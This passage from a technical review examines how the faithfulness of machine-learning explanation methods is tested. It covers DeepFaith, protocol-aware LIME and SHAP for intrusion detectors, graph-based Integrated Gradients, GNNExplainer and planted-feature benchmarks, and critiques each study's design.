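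DeepFaith did learn from the metrics that judge it, in two ways. To produce its training examples, Guo, Ding and colleagues generated explanations with existing methods, scored them on all ten metrics and discarded any that fell below a threshold on even one. They also trained the network to maximize the correlation

$$\tau\Bigl[\sum_{i\in I}s_i,\ \Delta(I)\Bigr]$$

over many sets $I$ of deleted features, where $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $\Delta(I)$ is the change in the output when the whole set is gone. Four of the ten metrics measure this same correlation. The test used inputs that DeepFaith had not seen in training, so the results show that it learned to do well on the metrics in general. They are weak evidence that it describes models more accurately than its rivals in any other sense.

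The designers also offer a proof that a single explanation can be optimal on all ten metrics. The proof assumes that some explanation has the best possible correlation for every choice of deleted sets, which can be impossible when the effects of features cancel out. Suppose that deleting either of two features changes the output by 0.3, but deleting both changes nothing. Both features need positive scores to reflect the single deletions, but adding those scores then gives the largest predicted change for the pair.

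Another weakness of the comparison is that LIME and KernelSHAP had only 10 altered copies of each input to learn from, whereas Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME 500. The two methods' poor ranks are therefore weak evidence of how well they work with a normal number of copies. DeepFaith is also less general than its paper's description suggests. The training procedure works across domains, but each trained explainer serves only one model and one dataset, so its success does not show that one explainer can serve every task equally well. A fairer test of DeepFaith's fidelity would use a measure it was not trained on.

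## Evidence from adding domain rules to a general method

Most experiments so far compared algorithms that differ in several ways, as LEMNA and LIME do, so a gap between their scores does not show how much domain knowledge contributed. A better test would change only a general method's assumptions about the domain and run both versions on the same model. Jang and colleagues came close to this when they built TIMING from Integrated Gradients.

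*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes three choices behind any explanation method that works by removing features: how to remove them, which model output to examine, and how to summarise the effects. The choices are independent, so researchers can test the effect of domain rules by adding them to the removal step and leaving the rest unchanged.

A difference between two versions of a method means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same version. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* reports an experiment with a random forest that predicts income from census records. The forest stayed fixed, but it received the midpoint of each person's age band instead of their exact age. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it normally varies between runs in all six main comparisons. LIME's did so in only two, so any before-and-after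 comparison of LIME calls for caution.

### Protocol rules in four explanation methods

El-Mahmoud and colleagues applied this design to network intrusion detectors, which classify records of network traffic as attacks or harmless connections. They used four public datasets and three kinds of classifier: a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. Their rules for valid inputs cover allowed values (a packet count cannot be negative), order (the longest packet is at least as long as the average one), protocols (a TCP-only flag must be 0 outside TCP) and arithmetic (the range of packet lengths equals the maximum minus the minimum).

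A repair routine enforces the rules in a fixed order. Suppose an altered copy describes a connection that uses UDP but has a TCP-only flag set. Its shortest packet is 400 bytes and its longest is 900, but the recorded range is 700. The routine sets the flag to 0 and the range to 500 before the copy goes to the detector.

| Method | General version | Protocol-aware version | Are all inputs sure to obey the rules? |
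|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | adds random noise to the record | samples a protocol and values typical of it, adds noise to continuous features, then repairs | yes |
| KernelSHAP | fills in unknown features from background records | fills them in from harmless records, then repairs | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | follows a straight line from an all-zero record | starts from a real record near the decision threshold and changes discrete features in whole steps | no |
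| DeepLIFT | compares with an all-zero record | compares with the same kind of real record | no |

Protocol-aware LIME samples a protocol for each perturbed copy of a connection according to how often each protocol appears in the training data, so a copy of a TCP connection may become a UDP connection. It then draws the copy's discrete features from training records with that protocol. It fits the same type of surrogate as standard LIME.

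The new version of Integrated Gradients first moves the continuous features along a straight line while the discrete ones keep their starting values. It then switches the discrete features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. This avoids half-set flags, but the attributions can depend on the order of the switches. The detector described earlier requires both TCP and the flag, so whichever switches second gets all the credit. Switching the flag first also creates an impossible record, with a TCP flag but without TCP.

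Only the repair step and the sampling by protocol use knowledge about networks. In any domain, anyone with training data can pick a real record near the decision threshold, so the comparisons for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT mainly test a better baseline. For SHAP, the study used KernelSHAP and faster versions for decision trees and neural networks. The faster versions received the harmless background records but no repair. El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report which version they ran on which classifier, so it is unclear how many of the SHAP results involve the rules.

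### Mixed results for intrusion detection

To measure faithfulness, El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the top-ranked features with their averages and recorded how much the detector's score for the correct class dropped. They then calculated the correlation between these drops and the sizes of the attributions. A correlation of 1 is ideal, and a negative correlation means that features with larger attributions tended to have smaller effects. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

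| Classifier | Method | General version | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Neural network | LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | LIME | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.23 | 0.18 |

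Four averages rose and four fell. LIME's results are the most relevant because its protocol-aware version certainly used the rules. Across 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, LIME's score rose in five, fell in six and stayed the same in one. The score changed sign in five combinations, including all four with the neural network. In one of the five, it rose from −0.05 to 0.20 on the NSL-KDD dataset, and in the other four it fell from positive to negative. The protocol-aware version did better for all three classifiers on NSL-KDD, but worse for all three on another dataset, UNSW-NB15.

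Whether this result counts against the idea that domain rules make explanations more faithful depends on what the explanations are meant to describe. The test replaces features with averages, so it can create impossible records itself. For the detector that checks only the flag, an explanation built from repaired copies gives the protocol and the flag equal credit. When the test changes the protocol alone, the alarm continues, so the explanation gets a worse score. That is fair if the aim is to describe the detector's code, but it penalises a correct explanation if the aim is to describe behaviour on real traffic.

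This flaw probably does not explain the whole pattern, because the random forest's average for LIME rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on the same test. The flaw could still explain both results if the neural network's output is more erratic than the forest's on impossible records. That is plausible, since a forest's output stays constant beyond the range of its training data while a network's can keep changing. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not record how often their test or the general methods broke the rules, but list this as future work.

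The share of altered copies that break physical rules can vary widely. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to five numerical features of census records, and 72.9% of the copies broke a physical rule. Most of those had a negative capital gain or capital loss. If both amounts start at zero, noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three-quarters of the copies. Noise that preserved the correlations between features produced violations in 73.2% of copies. With a different set of six features, LIME's own sampling produced them in 0.2%.

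Traffic records contain many counts that are often zero, so the general version of LIME probably broke the rules often. If ten counts in a record are zero, independent noise would make at least one negative in 99.9% of copies. Measuring how often the general version breaks the rules would also allow a direct test of the weak form of the claim, under which the rules should help most on the datasets where it breaks them most.

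El-Mahmoud and colleagues also changed LIME's sampling at the same time as they added repair. Mixing protocols in the neighbourhood could have lowered the scores even if repair raised them, or the reverse. Testing one version with only the new sampling and another with only repair would have separated the effects.

Burger isolated part of the sampling step, using a random forest trained on the same kind of census data. The experiment kept LIME's weighting and surrogate but replaced its artificial copies of the record being explained with similar real records. Burger then shuffled the values within each column, which broke the relations between features without changing the values themselves. After shuffling, the most important feature differed from the original in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger drew a second sample of real records. Yet the surrogates predicted the forest's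 output on other real records almost equally well, with mean squared errors between 0.0064 and 0.0066.

LIME's own sampling had an error of 0.0172, nearly three times as large. Its copies were both more spread out and less realistic, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the larger error. The shuffling also disturbed the data only mildly, because the records already came from a small neighbourhood and the shuffled ones rarely looked unusual. The results suggest that sampling near the input may matter more than preserving every relation between features, but the experiment did not test rules as strict as those of network protocols.

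### Repeatability, altered features and retraining

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each method several times on the same record and measured how much the sets of top features overlapped (the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set). Two lists of five features would score 0.67 if they shared four features and 0.43 if they shared three.

The general version of LIME scored a perfect 1.0 for repeatability in six settings (all three classifiers on both UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018), where the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575. In each of the other six settings, the protocol-aware version was more repeatable, averaging 0.58 compared with 0.31 for the general version. The protocol-aware version's average repeatability was therefore about the same in both groups.

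A perfect score is surprising for a method that samples at random. It could mean that a few features clearly dominated, or that the runs on those two datasets reused the same random numbers. El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the random seeds or the number of copies per run. The fall to 0.575 may reflect real uncertainty that the general version missed, or it could come from a noisier neighbourhood. In either case, the fall is evidence about stability, not fidelity.

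The rules did better when the experimenters altered some features of a record and checked whether the explanation ranked those features highly. With LIME, the share of altered features ranked first rose from 0.064 to 0.152, the share in the top three rose from 0.200 to 0.384, and the average rank of an altered feature improved from 73.0 to 41.2. With SHAP, the average rank improved from 123.0 to 87.5, but the share ranked first rose only from 0 to 0.038.

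This resembles a planted-feature test, except that the experimenters changed the input rather than the model. An altered feature may have had little effect on the output, in which case a faithful explanation should rank it low. The study shows a clear gain over LIME, but it reports no result for a random ranking, so the gain over chance is unclear.

A method that loses faithfulness can still pick more useful features. In another experiment, El-Mahmoud and colleagues used each method's attributions to discard most features, then trained new classifiers on the rest. With the general Integrated Gradients, they discarded 88.5% of the features, and F1, a measure of classification performance, fell by 2.25 percentage points. With the new version, they discarded 90.5% and F1 fell by only 0.89 points, even though the method's faithfulness score had dropped from 0.57 to 0.43. The two results are compatible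 because retraining tests which features carry information about attacks, while the faithfulness score depends on which features the original network used.

### Integrated Gradients along the edges of a graph

In a citation network, each node is a paper with its own features, and a link joins two papers if one cites the other. Integrated Gradients ignores this structure when it moves in a straight line from an artificial baseline to a node's features. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, replaced the line with a walk through the graph. Their method, GB-IG, starts at one of the nodes farthest from the node it explains and follows the shortest paths between them. For a path through nodes $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$, feature $j$ gets the score

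$$\sum_i\bigl[X(\gamma_{i+1})-X(\gamma_i)\bigr]_j\,\frac{\partial F(X(\gamma_i),A)}{\partial x_j},$$

where $X(\gamma_i)$ contains the features of node $\gamma_i$ and $A$ records the links. GB-IG divides each path's score by the path's length and adds up the results. Every set of features on the way belongs to a real node.

That realism reduces accuracy because a shortest path may have only a few large steps, while ordinary Integrated Gradients takes many small ones. Suppose a model outputs $x^2$ and a path goes from $x=0$ to $x=1$ in a single step. The gradient at the start is 0, so the feature gets a score of 0 although the output rises by 1.

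Simpson and colleagues compared GB-IG with three versions of Integrated Gradients, whose baselines were zeros, random values, and the input with added noise. All four methods explained the same kind of graph network. To test fidelity, they set the features of the important nodes to zero and measured the average drop in the predicted probability. The first four rows of the table are artificial graphs built around a house or circle shape, in which linked nodes are either similar or dissimilar. The last three are standard citation datasets.

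| Graph | Best ordinary version | GB-IG |
|---|---|---|
| House, similar neighbours | 0.0212 | 0.0233 |
| House, dissimilar neighbours | 0.0339 | 0.0557 |
| Circle, similar neighbours | 0.0190 | 0.0422 |
| Circle, dissimilar neighbours | below 0 | 0.0114 |
| Pubmed | 0.0027 | 0.0177 |
| Cora | 0.0079 | 0.0067 |
| CiteSeer | 0.0042 | 0.0132 |

GB-IG did best on six of the seven, but the effects are small, with a drop of less than six percentage points even in its best result. On the citation datasets it also marked more nodes as important, about 22% on Pubmed compared with 7% for the next-best method. Deleting three times as many nodes should cause a larger drop even if the ranking is no better. The comparison on the artificial graphs is fairer because the explanations were similar in size.

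On those graphs, GB-IG's explanations also overlapped far more with the house or circle that the experimenters had built in. Its overlap scores were between 0.10 and 0.23, and no ordinary version scored above 0.062. This is good evidence that the walk finds structure in the graph, but weaker evidence of fidelity, since the network may have classified nodes by other means.

The experiment also changed both the path and the baseline when it introduced GB-IG. Using a straight line from the same distant node would have shown whether the walk itself helped, but Simpson and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test a random ranking or compare GB-IG with established methods for graphs such as GNNExplainer.

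### Financial expertise in Shapley values

Domain knowledge can also guide the choice of units and baseline while the algorithm stays the same. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) calculated ordinary Shapley values for language models that read financial text, but they chose which phrases to score and what neutral wording to substitute when a phrase was treated as absent.

One example used FinBERT, a model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. It gave 0.94 to a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter. The baseline mentioned a financial statement for the year and had no adjective. "Strong" got an attribution of 0.95 and "earnings" got 0.05. When Chen and Guo changed "strong" to "stable", the attributions became 0.57 for "stable" and 0.34 for "earnings", because "stable" sounds positive only with "earnings".

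Chen and Guo proved that these attributions obey several rules inspired by finance. For example, if a phrase does not lower the model's score in any context, its attribution cannot be negative. This is because a Shapley value is an average of the changes the phrase causes, and an average of non-negative numbers cannot be negative. The same argument works for blood tests or network traffic, so the rules are desirable properties of a general method, not evidence for tailoring.

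Whether the rules hold also depends on how the model behaves. Chen and Guo write that a section describing a company's risks should always have a non-negative attribution. But if a model lowers its risk score after reading such a section, a faithful attribution has to be negative. Their hedge fund example shows the value of an explanation that contradicts expert opinion. BART-Large-MNLI, a general language model, classified the fund as 64% technology and 14% finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 0.50 to the technology score, while "quantitative investment management" added only 0.11 to the finance score. These attributions revealed that the model gave little weight to financial terms.

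In the main experiment, ChatGPT 5.2 rated the risks in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10. Each risk heading and all the text under it counted as one feature. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022 scored 10. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 of this, market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and general risks for 0.22. The bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates and a run on its deposits, so the result looks sensible.

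It provides little evidence about fidelity, however, because the model had always read the sections that were supposed to be removed. The experimenters gave it the full report in a single prompt and asked it to state a score for each of the 64 possible combinations of headings. The Shapley values therefore explain its guesses about shorter reports, not its responses to them. The experimenters also told it to give generic risk statements a score of 0, which probably contributed to the low value for general risks.

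A study of the shoe company Crocs avoided this problem. The experimenters used the 2020 report as the baseline for the 2021 report and submitted each mixture of old and new sections to the model separately. The model rated the 2021 report 5.33 points riskier than the 2020 report. Financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80 points, which fits the debt Crocs took on to buy another shoe brand. Economic risks contributed −0.70 points as the pandemic eased.

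Chen and Guo also found that deleting the highest-ranked headings changed the scores more than deleting the lowest-ranked ones. This supports the rankings, but for the two banks in the study, the evidence is convincing only if the model received shortened reports in that test. Chen and Guo did not compare their choices with an untailored version, such as Shapley values for individual paragraphs. Their study shows that expert choices can make an explanation readable, but not that they make it more faithful.

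### A better surrogate without domain knowledge

General methods can also improve without any domain rules. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, traces low fidelity to several causes, including poor sampling, a surrogate that is too simple and unsuitable features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) addressed the sampling and the surrogate with HF-LIME, presented in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. HF-LIME draws its copies directly from a ball around the input, so it wastes few on distant points that would get little weight. It then fits a surrogate made of straight segments that meet at chosen points, such as one that is flat up to $x=3$ and rises afterwards.

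Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and LEMON on five tabular datasets, using three kinds of classifier and six neighbourhood sizes. LEMON is an earlier method that samples from the same kind of ball as HF-LIME but keeps a linear surrogate. On average, LEMON's root mean square error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. HF-LIME and LEMON sample in the same way, so the difference between them comes from the surrogate. For a random forest trained on diabetes data with the smallest neighbourhood, the errors were 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME. LEMON did better than HF-LIME in only two of the 90 settings.

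These gains strengthen the earlier suspicion that much of LEMNA's advantage over LIME came from its more flexible surrogate. LEMNA's error on PDF files was 78% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME achieved a reduction more than half as large on unrelated data without using any domain knowledge, although the percentages are not directly comparable.

HF-LIME's results are averages of how well the surrogate matches the model's outputs, and an average can hide errors close to the input. In another of Burger's experiments, on explaining a neural network near its decision boundary, the surrogates' mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the input. Only 4.3% of the test copies were that close. The ball around an input can also contain impossible records, because HF-LIME does not check for them.

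A low error also does not guarantee that the user sees good attributions. HF-LIME scores each feature by adding up the coefficients on its segments, even those that have no influence at the input. Suppose the surrogate is flat up to $x=3$ and then rises with a slope of 5, and the input has $x=1$. The feature gets a score of 5, although changing it slightly would not affect the surrogate's output.

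## Evidence from models whose decision features are known

In a removal test, nobody knows in advance which features the model relies on, so a poor score may come from a bad explanation or from the model's reaction to strange inputs. A planted-feature test avoids this uncertainty by using a model whose decision features the experimenter already knows. A careful version has six steps:

1. Plant a feature that determines the correct label, and make sure that nothing else predicts it.
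2. Train a model until it classifies new examples almost perfectly.
3. Change the planted feature alone and check that the output changes. Then change other features and check that it does not.
4. Run the general and the tailored methods on the same inputs with the same amount of computation.
5. Score how highly each method ranks the planted feature.
6. Repeat the scoring with random rankings and with an untrained copy of the model.

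The untrained copy matters because a method may find the planted feature without relying on the model. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Adebayo and colleagues that some image explanation methods behave much like edge detectors, so the pictures they produce can look sensible even if they reveal little about the network.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose we make 2,000 graphs with 30 edges each. Half contain a ring of five edges, and the other half contain the same ring with one edge moved elsewhere. A network learns to tell them apart with 99% accuracy. Cutting a ring edge lowers its average probability for "ring" from 0.97 to 0.06, while cutting any other edge lowers it only to 0.95, so the network relies on the ring. Each explanation method is allowed up to 300 runs of the network per graph, and we count how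 many of the five edges it ranks highest belong to the ring.

| Ranking | Ring edges found, trained network | Ring edges found, untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| General method | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Tailored method | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The tailored method scores higher on the trained network, but it also finds three of the five edges when applied to a network that has learned nothing, perhaps because it is biased towards closed shapes. Its explanation of the trained network may still be accurate, but most of its score is not evidence of that. We could test this by training another network to classify the same graphs by the colour of their nodes. If the tailored method still highlighted the rings, its explanation would reflect the graphs rather than the network.

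### The rule in the data and the rule in the model

Many experimenters skip the third step and assume that an accurate model must have learned the rule that generated the labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *AttributionLab*. They designed images in which objects in the centre and near the edge were both supposed to matter. A network reached 100% accuracy on its training images but used only the objects near the edge. An explanation that left out the centre would be correct, but it would lose points on a test based on the labelling rule.

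The same problem affects popular graph datasets. One consists of a random graph with "houses" (a square with a triangle on top) attached, and the whole house counts as the right explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone predicts the label nearly as well. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar dataset in which half the graphs contain a three-by-three grid of nodes. The rest of the graph contains no squares, so a network needs to detect only one square. If it relies on a single square, a faithful explanation marks four of the nine grid nodes and seems to miss the other five.

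Redundancy also makes the intervention harder. The grid contains four squares, and cutting an edge at a corner leaves three intact, so the output may not change even if the network relies on squares. Cutting the edges directly above and below the centre node breaks all four. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) cites a related warning from Faber and colleagues that comparing a method with only one of several equally valid explanations can make the method look worse than it is.

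Networks can also learn to recognize one class and treat the other as a default, which Longa and colleagues call laziness. In one of their tasks, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains both a grid and a house, and to class 0 if it contains only one of them. Explanations for class 1 were much better, which suggests that the networks detected the combination and predicted class 0 otherwise. If so, no shape in a class 0 graph is the reason for the prediction, and an explanation can't identify one.

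In another task, the class depends on how many star shapes a graph contains. Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks four inputs containing only stars, from one star to four. Every network put all four inputs in the class for three or four stars. The networks evidently did not use the stars alone, although these inputs were also unlike anything in the training data.

A low score in these tests is therefore ambiguous. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, notes that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth. A high score is more informative, provided that the same method scores low on an untrained network, because an explanation is unlikely to find a feature that the model did not use.

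### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues removed the ambiguity by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network looks at coloured patches on a plain background and names the colour that covers the most pixels. It recognizes colours with simple number detectors. Let ReLU be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

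equals 1 for whole numbers above $i$ and 0 for the rest, and

$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\bigr)$$

equals 1 only if $x=N$. For $N=5$, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1 and an input of 7 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three such detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and later layers count the pixels that match. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and every patch pixel matters equally by construction.

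The researchers compared each method's attributions with this known answer. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted pixels that are important with the share of important pixels that the method highlights. A method passed if it scored at least 0.5.

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | black baseline | fails |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline in the background colour | passes |
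| Occlusion | black baseline | fails |
| Occlusion | baseline in the background colour | passes |
| LIME | regions from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | fails |
| LIME | regions from the Quickshift algorithm | passes, but would fail at 0.6 |
| LIME | regions from SAM, a large segmentation network | passes, also at 0.6 |

The background was a very dark grey (20 on a scale from 0 to 255), which most people would barely distinguish from black. The difference still affects Integrated Gradients, which gives a pixel no credit if it equals its baseline value. With the correct baseline, no background pixel gets credit.

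DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often got the sign of their contributions wrong, so it passed when the researchers ignored signs and failed when they scored positive and negative contributions separately.

This is some of the clearest support for the weak form of the claim, because the same algorithm passed or failed on the same network depending on whether its baseline or its regions suited the images. However, choosing the correct settings took little expertise. Anyone who looked at the images could have chosen the background colour, and SAM is itself a general-purpose tool. The general methods needed suitable settings but did not have to be replaced by tailored methods.

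### GNNExplainer and the sign of the gradient

Graphs suit planted-feature tests because researchers can easily attach a known shape to a random graph. Researchers can also use graphs to compare explainers designed for them with gradient methods borrowed from images. The models are graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly updates its numbers by combining them with its neighbours'.

GNNExplainer is one of the oldest and best-known tailored methods. It gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, which controls how much information passes along that edge, and adjusts the weights step by step to solve

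$$\min_\Omega\ \mathrm{CE}\bigl(Y,\Phi(G_\Omega)\bigr)+\alpha\lVert\Omega\rVert_1+\beta H(\Omega).$$

Here $\Omega$ contains the edge weights and $\Phi(G_\Omega)$ is the network's output on the weighted graph. The first term (cross-entropy) grows as the network assigns a lower probability to its original prediction $Y$. The second term penalizes the total weight, which keeps the explanation small, and the third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The final weights are the attributions.

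He, Rafiey and colleagues showed that this procedure can come close to a very simple gradient method. The adjustments follow the gradient, so an edge's weight climbs to 1 if raising it always helps the prediction and falls to 0 if raising it always hurts. Suppose a network subtracts the number of a node's blue neighbours from the number of its red ones and predicts "red" if the result is positive. For a node with three red neighbours, one blue and two grey, the gradients are 1 for each red edge, −1 for the blue edge and 0 for the grey ones. GNNExplainer gives the red edges a weight of 1 and the blue edge 0. The size penalty pushes the grey edges to 0 as well, so a reader can't tell that the blue neighbour counted against the prediction.

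In an experiment of this kind with 2,000 nodes, GNNExplainer's weights were nearly identical to a list that marked every edge whose gradient was positive, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means the same pattern). Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class and subtracting the results recovered the negative evidence, with a similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients. On a harder task, predicting each node's distance from the nearest infected node, GNNExplainer's similarity to the positive-gradient list was 0.847.

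The mathematical argument requires that the sign of an edge's gradient stay the same while the edge's weight falls from 1 to 0. He, Rafiey and colleagues found that this usually held when networks classified nodes, but that nearly every edge's gradient changed sign at some point when they classified whole graphs.

On some tasks, then, GNNExplainer is roughly a gradient method that discards the size of the gradients. He, Rafiey and colleagues suggest this may explain why ordinary edge gradients have outperformed it on some real datasets. GNNExplainer also takes far more computation than a plain gradient, which needs one forward and one backward pass. In *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024) ran it for 300 to 500 rounds of adjustment.

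### The benchmarks of 2021 and 2022

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021) built tests at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a network had to detect a benzene ring or a three-membered ring in a molecule. At the next, it predicted whether a molecule causes mutations or liver damage, and the correct explanations were fragments that chemists already consider dangerous. The hardest level used pairs of molecules with similar structures but very different properties, and the correct explanation was the part that differed.

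They explained four kinds of graph network, mostly with general gradient methods. The more specialized methods were a search for important fragments and, for one network, the attention weights it uses to combine information from neighbours. They did not test GNNExplainer. Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input generally did best, especially on GraphNet and CMPNN.

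On the ring tasks, the networks were almost perfect and the explanations clearly beat random rankings. On the hardest level, the F1 scores were only between 0.104 and 0.294, but the networks had learned little there, and an explanation can't reveal a chemical rule the network never learned. On one of the two datasets, the networks ranked an active molecule above an inactive one only 56% to 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

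The liver results have the opposite problem. The explanations reached an accuracy of 0.835 to 0.938, although the networks chose the right one of three classes only 38% to 43% of the time. Always choosing the largest class would give the right answer for about 39% of the compounds in the full dataset. The networks are very unlikely to have made good use of the dangerous fragments, so the explanations may score highly because atoms outside those fragments are easy to label correctly.

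In a much broader study, which first appeared in 2022, Longa and colleagues tested twelve explanation methods on eight kinds of graph network and six artificial datasets. They excluded networks that failed to learn the task, and scored each explanation on how closely it matched the planted shape and on a removal test. The table lists some of the combinations that did well.

| Task | Network | Leading methods | Kind of method |
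|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a grid? | GraphConv | RG-Explainer, SubgraphX | tailored |
| Is there a grid? | GCN, GIN | RG-Explainer | tailored |
| Are there both a grid and a house? | GCN, Cheb, MinCutPool | PGExplainer | tailored |
| Are there two stars? | GIN | Integrated Gradients, CAM | general |
| What colour is the one-coloured house? | GraphConv, Set2Set | edge gradients, Integrated Gradients, PGExplainer | both |
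| Where in a house is this node? | GCN | PGExplainer | tailored |
| Is an infected node one or two steps away? | GraphSAGE | GradCAM, Integrated Gradients | general |

This study offers evidence for both general and tailored methods. When networks classified whole graphs, the tailored families did better on average, but the best combinations of method and network used general methods on GraphConv. Plain gradients were best at matching the planted shape, and Integrated Gradients had the best removal score. When networks classified single nodes, the gradient family led on average by both measures, but the most dependable individual method was GNNExplainer, which is tailored to graph networks.

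Whether a method scores edges or nodes may explain part of the pattern. Both of the winning general methods scored edges, and on whole graphs, methods that scored edges generally beat those that scored nodes. Longa and colleagues point out that the node methods were all adapted from other fields. A gradient method uses the same mathematics to score edges as to score nodes, so switching it to edges is a small amount of tailoring, but this may have been enough to make it competitive.

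The network design also affected how hard a model was to explain. For whole graphs, GCN was the easiest to explain and GIN the hardest, although GIN is not much more complicated. Longa and colleagues suspect that designers developed most explainers on GCN. A method tailored to one kind of data may therefore also be tailored to one network design.

### Tailoring to the network's own calculation

Two later methods use knowledge of how a graph network computes its output, without assuming which shapes matter. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces GATT, a method for networks with attention weights. People often explain these networks by averaging an edge's attention weights over all layers, which ignores what happens to the information after it passes along the edge. GATT instead follows each route to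 the node being classified and multiplies the weights along it.

In one of Shin and colleagues' examples, an edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Information that crosses it in the first layer then passes through a step with a weight of 0.25, so GATT gives the edge a score of 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. Averaging the edge's two weights would give 0.575. Shin and colleagues report that GATT was more faithful than averaging and also matched the known answers better.

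He, Rafiey and colleagues improved a method that searches for the most important path through a network. The older version reduced computation by averaging over the neurons at each node. Theirs kept the neurons separate until the last layer and took about the same time. When a network predicted the distance to an infected node, the new version recovered the exact infection path in 99.07% of cases, up from 91.12%. Both versions used the same knowledge of graphs, so the gain came from a more accurate calculation.

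### When removal scores and known features disagree

A removal test that measures fidelity well should favour explanations that contain the known decision features. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) checked this in *GInX-Eval*, using three artificial rankings of graph edges. "Truth" put the planted edges first, "Inverse" put them last and "Random" shuffled them. They ran the network on each explanation alone and measured how little its prediction changed. They used all the edge weights for the artificial rankings, but only the ten highest-ranked edges for real explanation methods.

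The true explanation scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on four of the five datasets with known answers. Random came first on one dataset and Inverse on another. A likely reason is that the networks were never trained on a planted shape without the rest of its graph. In one dataset of toxic molecules, the network treated the fragments that an explanation kept more like harmless molecules.

Amara and colleagues then removed the top edges and fine-tuned the network on the damaged graphs. After fine-tuning, removing unimportant edges no longer hurt accuracy on a dataset of houses and grids, while removing the planted edges hurt it quickly. Gradient methods had beaten GNNExplainer on the original test, but after fine-tuning they fell below it on all but one dataset.

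This result is weak evidence for tailoring because the random ranking did about as well as the true one on all but one of the datasets. GNNExplainer's score was close to both, so the test does not show that its explanations were better than chance.

Rezaei and colleagues instead trained new networks from scratch, once on the edges that a method ranked highest and once on those it ranked lowest. GNNExplainer was again close to random in most of their experiments. GradCAM, a gradient method from image research, was fairly steady. PGExplainer did very well with one network on graphs that contained either a ring or a house, but was no better than random when the researchers added a third shape.

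Their pictures suggest why retraining can underrate GradCAM. On the ring-or-house graphs, GradCAM highlighted only one of the two shapes for one network. A new network could still learn the task from the other shape, which remained among the low-ranked edges, so GradCAM seemed to have ranked important edges too low. But if the original network used only the rings, GradCAM correctly ranked the houses low.

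The hand-set network of Zhang, Li and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison because its decision features are known with certainty. They ranked explanation methods by three removal-type tests and by agreement with the known features, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. They did this for two versions of the network, one that ignored unfamiliar colours and one that reacted to them unpredictably.

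| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (add the top pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (remove the top pixels first) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compare summed scores with changes in output) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three tests became less reliable when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours, and insertion became useless. Even without that problem, the agreement was far from perfect.

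Some graph results are more encouraging. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) combined necessity and sufficiency into one removal score and found that it correlated strongly with known-feature scores on three datasets. Longa and colleagues also found that the two kinds of score agreed on the grid task. But on their grid-and-house task, the scores rose together for class 1 and moved in opposite directions for class 0, which is probably the default class. A removal test can therefore work for one class and fail for another in the same dataset.

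### Scoring explanations by out-of-distribution generalization

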